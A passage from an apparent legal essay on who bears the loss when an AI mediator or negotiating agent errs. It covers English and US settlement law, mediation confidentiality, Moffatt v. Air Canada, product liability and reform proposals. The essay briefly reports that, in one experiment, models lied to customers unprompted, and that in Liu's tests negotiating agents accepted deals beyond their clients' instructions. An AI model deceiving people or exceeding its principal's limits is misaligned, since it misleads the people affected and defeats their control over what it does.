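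Other arrangements are much cheaper. At the same rate, it costs £10 for a person to spend 15 minutes reading a whole session before the parties sign. Review on request costs an average of £4 per dispute if a party requests it in one dispute in ten and each review takes an hour. A £20,000 annual audit costs £2 per dispute for a service with 10,000 disputes a year, but £200 for a service with 100. A court or regulator could solve that problem by running one audit for all the small services that use the same system.

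The cost of referrals is harder to reduce. If each of the 135 referrals in the example costs £200, the total is £27,000, or £27 per dispute on the platform, which is more than half of Simply Resolved's fee. The company could refer fewer people, but would then miss more people who are under threat. Public funding might be better, since a court that sends people to an AI mediator to reduce its backlog saves money on every case that settles.

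The cost objection is strongest against prior approval in small disputes. A tenant with an £800 claim may be better off with an imperfect AI mediator than with none because proper supervision costs too much. But the objection doesn't justify dropping all oversight. In these examples, reading the session before signing, reviewing one dispute in ten and auditing a large service together cost £16 per dispute and would catch several problems that the £80 reviewer would miss.

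## Liability and undoing a settlement

Some mistakes will get past any reviewer that a £25 service can afford. A party who has already signed can try to undo the settlement, which means another dispute with the other party, or keep the settlement and claim compensation from whoever caused the mistake.

Suppose an independent company's AI mediator tells the supplier, in a private session, that its six years to sue have run out. The mediator has counted from the date of the order instead of the date payment fell due, and the supplier still has four months left. Thinking its £10,000 claim is worthless, the supplier accepts £3,600.

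### Four ways to attack the settlement

The supplier's natural argument is misrepresentation, a false statement of fact or law that persuades someone to make a contract. An English court can then rescind the contract, which means cancelling it and putting both sides back where they started. But the customer didn't make the false statement the supplier relied on. Normally the other party or someone acting for it must have made the statement, or the other party must have known about it. The supplier would have a much better case if the customer's own negotiating agent had given the wrong date, or if the customer were a retailer running its own AI mediator.

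A contract can also fail if both parties made the same fundamental mistake when they agreed to it. The closest English case is the Court of Appeal's *Brennan v Bolt Burdon (A Firm) and Others* (2004), also about a claim dropped because it seemed too late. Margaret Brennan, a council tenant in London, said that gas from a faulty boiler had injured her. Her papers reached the council on a Saturday, just in time, but judges had interpreted the court rules to mean that such papers counted as arriving on the Monday, which was too late. Her solicitor agreed in February 2002 to drop the claim against the council. In July, the Court of Appeal rejected that interpretation in another case.

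The judges still held her to the deal. Under *Brennan v Bolt Burdon and Others*, a shared mistake of law can undo a settlement only if it makes the contract impossible to perform. Courts should not reopen settlements over a later change in the law without "some truly exceptional reason".

The law was in doubt when Brennan settled, and Collins (2010), in *Settlement Agreements, Legal Information and the Mistake of Law Rule in Contract*, reads the judgment as saying that her solicitor had bargained that risk away. Allen & Overy's *A misprediction is not a mistake* (2020) describes a later High Court case that ended the same way. The supplier can argue that its case is different because its date was plainly wrong on the day it signed. But it isn't impossible for the customer to pay £3,600, and the price suggests the customer didn't share the mistake. A customer who thought the claim was out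 of time would have paid at most the £1,500 it would cost to fight it. By agreeing to £3,600, this customer showed that it put the supplier's chance of winning at 21% or more.

Duress means illegitimate pressure that leaves a party no reasonable choice but to agree. A wrong date isn't a threat, so a claim of duress fails unless the mediator did something else, such as inventing a midnight deadline. Even then, the pressure would have come from the mediator, not the customer.

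Unconscionability covers grossly unfair terms that one party gets by exploiting the other's serious weakness. The supplier that settled at £3,600 is £100 better off than if it had gone to court, so the terms are hardly oppressive. The wife who gave up a pension for $40,000, when a court would have awarded about $150,000, has a stronger case, especially if her husband knew she was mistaken.

American courts rarely accept these arguments. Coben (2019), in *Evaluating the Singapore Convention Through a U.S.-Centric Litigation Lens*, collected 620 court opinions from 2013 to 2017 in which someone resisted a mediated settlement. The courts enforced 69% of the settlements.

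| Ground | Main obstacle for the supplier | US opinions | Settlement enforced anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (fraud in the US figures) | The customer didn't make the statement | 63 | 86% |
| Mistake | The customer probably didn't share it | 43 | 74% |
| Duress | Wrong information isn't a threat | 65 | 88% |
| Unconscionability | £3,600 is more than court was worth | 15 | 93% |
| Misconduct by the mediator | The customer had no part in it | 16 | 100% |

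The mediators were human, and some of the numbers are small. Opinions in a legal database also leave out the cases where the other side quietly gave in. Still, it is striking that the argument closest to the supplier's real complaint, misconduct by the mediator, never succeeded. (Coben's own summary gives 95% for it, which is hardly more encouraging.)

Florida is more willing to undo a settlement when a court ordered the mediation. In *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine* (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2001), a wife had settled her divorce after seven or eight hours of mediation. She alleged that the mediator told her she had no right to her husband's federal pensions, that fighting over them would cost at least $70,000, and that he would tell the judge she was to blame if the talks failed. Pressure from a third person doesn't normally undo a contract in Florida, but the court made an exception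 because a court-ordered mediator is in effect an agent of the court. It sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the mediator had substantially broken the state's rules for mediators, and whether that had led to the settlement.

This exception might help the supplier if a Florida court had sent the dispute to the AI mediator. The rules the court quoted barred mediators from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact, and it is hard to say that software knowingly miscounts. But the rules also barred mediators from giving any opinion on how the court would resolve the dispute, and telling a party "your claim is out of time" comes close to doing that.

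### Proving what the mediator said

The supplier's best evidence is the chat, and confidentiality rules may keep it out of court. Under Illinois' *Uniform Mediation Act* (2014), a party can block most evidence of what anyone said during a mediation, though not the signed agreement. A party trying to undo the settlement has to persuade a judge, in a private hearing, that it can't get the evidence any other way and that its need substantially outweighs the interest in confidentiality. Even if the judge agrees, the court can't force the mediator to give evidence.

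The drafters' commentary, which the Maine Legislature reproduces, explains that parties would otherwise keep calling the mediator as a "tie-breaking witness", which would damage the mediator's impartiality. That reason is weak for a saved chat, because nobody has to take sides to read it. The operator of an AI mediator might still claim the same protection for its records. The supplier may be better off if the Act doesn't cover AI mediators, because there would be no privilege to overcome.

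California's rules are stricter than the model law. According to *Coming to Your State Soon?*, which compares the two, California makes no exception for later disputes over the settlement or even for malpractice claims. As a result, the supplier could be unable to use even a screenshot of the false statement.

English courts are more willing to examine settlement talks, and they admit evidence of them when a party claims that misrepresentation or undue influence led to the deal. In *Farm Assist v Defra* (2009), a judge refused to excuse a mediator from testifying about a settlement that a company said it had signed under duress.

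### What the supplier lost

Undoing the settlement may not be worthwhile. The supplier would hand back £3,600 and regain a claim worth £3,500 on average after costs, so it gains only if the customer then settles for more than £3,600. It also has to act quickly, because if it finds the error five months later and has not started a court case, its claim may by then really be out of time.

The mistake deprived the supplier of the chance to bargain for something near £5,000. Suppose a court accepts that there was a 70% chance the customer would have agreed to £5,000, and that otherwise the supplier would have sued. Without the error, the supplier's position would have been worth £4,550 (70% of £5,000 plus 30% of £3,500), so it lost £950.

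Claiming the £950 from the mediation company seems fairer than reopening the deal with a customer who did nothing wrong. Collins describes an economic argument that the law should place the risk of a mistake on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That is surely the company here, because it can check its limitation rules once for 10,000 disputes, while each supplier would have to pay a solicitor.

### When a party is bound by its own agent

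A party may also want to undo a deal that its own software made. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The customer therefore can't undo the settlement merely because the customer was asleep when its agent accepted £5,400.

The Act doesn't resolve what happens when an agent breaks its private instructions. On ordinary contract principles, the customer is probably bound at £5,400, even though it told the agent to ask before accepting more than £5,000, because the supplier couldn't see that limit and the customer chose to let software negotiate. The result would be different if the agent agreed to pay £54,000 for a £10,000 claim, because the supplier would know that something had gone wrong.

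UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national laws, draws a similar line. A party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the party knew, or should have known, this. Under this approach, many of the unauthorised acceptances in Liu's tests would probably bind the client, because they looked normal from outside. The client's only remedy would then be against the company that supplied the agent.

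### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case on a company's responsibility for its chatbot concerned a false statement rather than a deal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page of the site that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a partial refund.

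In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website. He also found that the airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had no good reason to expect customers to check one part of its site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid for the two flights and their price at the bereavement rate.

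The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also defended the case badly, giving no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it didn't produce. Rivers awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation, so the case doesn't establish that a company must honour every deal its chatbot offers.

Most of the reasoning also applies to the mediation company, which sold a service and let its software state the law. The argument is weakest on reliance, because an airline knows its own refund policy, whereas a business might reasonably be expected to ask a lawyer about a deadline, particularly if the company had warned it to. The American Arbitration Association's *Mediation* chatbot, for example, opens with a notice that its answers can be incorrect and that their accuracy isn't guaranteed.

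English law probably leads to a similar result. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published its legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in July 2026. The statement isn't binding, but English judges have followed the group's earlier work. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a business is more likely to be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, adopts the output or publishes it without adequate oversight. A court may reduce the damages if the claimant was careless too. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that no English court has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of anyone.

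The same principles apply to a party whose negotiating agent misleads the other side. Deceit would be hard to prove, because the developer or user must have intended the false statement or been reckless about whether it was true. In the customer-service experiment, many models lied to customers although no human had told them to. A claim for negligent misrepresentation fits those cases better, because it depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

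### Human mediators and immunity

If a human mediator asks a chatbot about the deadline and repeats its wrong answer, the supplier can argue that she failed to use reasonable skill and care. Enyo Law lists using an unsuitable model and failing to check its output among the ways a professional can be negligent with AI. Her employer may have to pay for her negligence, but nobody is vicariously liable for the AI itself, because it isn't a legal person.

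The mediator may have immunity, however. Florida's statute gave court-ordered mediators the same immunity as a judge, so the wife in *Vitakis-Valchine* might have her settlement set aside but still be unable to recover damages from the mediator. Other American courts have extended similar protection to court-appointed neutrals. In England, arbitrators have immunity by statute unless they act in bad faith, but mediators have no equivalent and usually rely on a clause in the mediation agreement.

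A private AI service would have difficulty claiming immunity from lawsuits. The usual justification for immunity is that judges, and people doing a judge's work, should decide without fear of being sued by whoever loses. A company selling mediations at £25 a side does no judicial work, and the threat of a lawsuit can't intimidate a language model. That threat would also do some good if it made the company test its software. A court that ran its own AI mediator would have a better argument for immunity, which is uncomfortable because people have less choice about using a court's service.

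### The developer, and the limits of product liability

The company that built the underlying model is harder to hold liable. Freshfields says the developer of a general-purpose model is usually less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses than the developer of a narrowly targeted application, but wrong statements of law are entirely foreseeable by now. However, English negligence law is reluctant to compensate purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility to the claimant, and a model developer has typically never dealt with the supplier. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* notes that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger", though a miscounted deadline seems a poor fit. If its contract allows, the mediation company may be able to recover from the developer part of what it pays.

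Product liability doesn't require the victim of a defective product to prove carelessness, but it is less promising than that suggests. In the UK it generally covers AI only when it is built into a physical product, and the Law Commission is reviewing whether that should change. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data.

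The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, and only natural persons can claim. This excludes the supplier on both counts, along with nearly everyone whose only complaint is that they settled for too little. The directive might cover an AI mediator that told a tenant like Brennan that her boiler was safe to use while the talks went on. But the company behind the mediator could still argue that the harm came from information, which is not a product under the directive's preamble.

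Ordinary consumer law gives consumers more protection. In the UK, a business must provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops it from contracting out of that duty. A tenant who paid £25 for an AI mediator could rely on this. The supplier, as a business customer, can't, but under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 a court can disregard an unreasonable clause excluding liability for negligence.

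### Proposals for reform

Several proposals would make these claims easier or less necessary. Most predate AI mediators or deal with other systems.

| Proposal | Who supports it | What it would reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for whoever deploys the chatbot | New York's bill S7263 | Wrong legal advice | Flattery and slight bias |
| Compulsory insurance | European Parliament (2020), for high-risk AI | Proven losses that a small company can't pay | Losses nobody can prove |
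| Preserved logs | EU AI Act, for high-risk AI; Enyo Law, as advice to parties | False statements, pressure, agents' lies and leaks | Errors nobody suspects |
| Cooling-off period | Nancy Welsh (2001), for court-connected mediation | Wrong law, pressure and some flattery | Slight bias |
| Limits on exclusion clauses | European Parliament (2020) | Any loss that a disclaimer would otherwise block | Losses nobody can prove |

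The cooling-off period would have helped the supplier most. Welsh, an American law professor, proposed in *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* that parties should have three days to withdraw from a mediated settlement, a right they could not waive. A half-hour call to a solicitor in that time would probably have exposed the wrong date. American law already gives older workers seven days to revoke many agreements that waive age-discrimination claims. But the other side can withdraw too, and a party that needs money or goods within days may not want to wait. A cooling-off period also doesn't help someone who is too pleased with the mediator to seek advice elsewhere.

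Insurance matters because these services are small. At £50 per dispute, one successful claim for £950 would use up the fees from 19 mediations. An insurer might also insist on testing an AI mediator before covering it, much as the Civil Mediation Council requires its registered mediators to carry insurance. But the European Parliament's proposal applied only to high-risk systems and never became law. The European Commission's narrower plan would have helped victims of high-risk AI get evidence from companies, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

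Logs would help with almost any claim, since without them it is the supplier's word against the company's. The AI Act generally requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but this rule would not cover most AI mediators, and six months is short for someone who has six years to sue. A useful record would also include the model's version and settings, so that an expert could run the dispute again. Keeping logs for a long time puts both sides' secrets at risk, so the company should probably encrypt private sessions and release them only on a court's order.

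### Harms too small to sue over

Moffatt had a screenshot, a web page that contradicted it and a figure for his loss. A party who gets £400 less because of how they write wouldn't know there was anything to prove, and would have none of this evidence.

Suppose an AI mediator's bias costs one party £400 in each of 10,000 disputes, or £4 million a year. If one in a thousand of those parties suspects bias and sues, and a tenth of those who sue win, the company pays £400 a year in damages. An audit costs £20,000, so it is cheaper for the company to leave the bias in place. Damages would match the harm only if the one successful claimant received the full £4 million, and courts don't award that for ordinary negligence.

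Preserved logs could make proof in an individual case easier than it is against a human mediator. An expert could run a swap test on the supplier's own dispute a few hundred times. If more fluent writing from the supplier raised the average proposal by £400, that would be decent evidence that style had cost this supplier money. The test wouldn't show how the customer would have replied, though, and nobody will pay an expert to run it over £400.

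Grouping the claims would spread the cost. This is difficult in England, because in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) the Supreme Court refused to let one person claim damages for millions of phone users without showing what each had lost. American class actions are more flexible, but many online services require users to waive the right to take part in them.

Individual claims can therefore deter operators from using a mediator that gets deadlines wrong, but probably not one with a slight, consistent bias. Deterring that requires someone who can act without a named victim. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can already fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, so an operator that advertised a neutral mediator despite having an audit that showed bias would risk a fine. An operator that had never run an audit would be harder to catch, which is a good reason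 to make audits compulsory.
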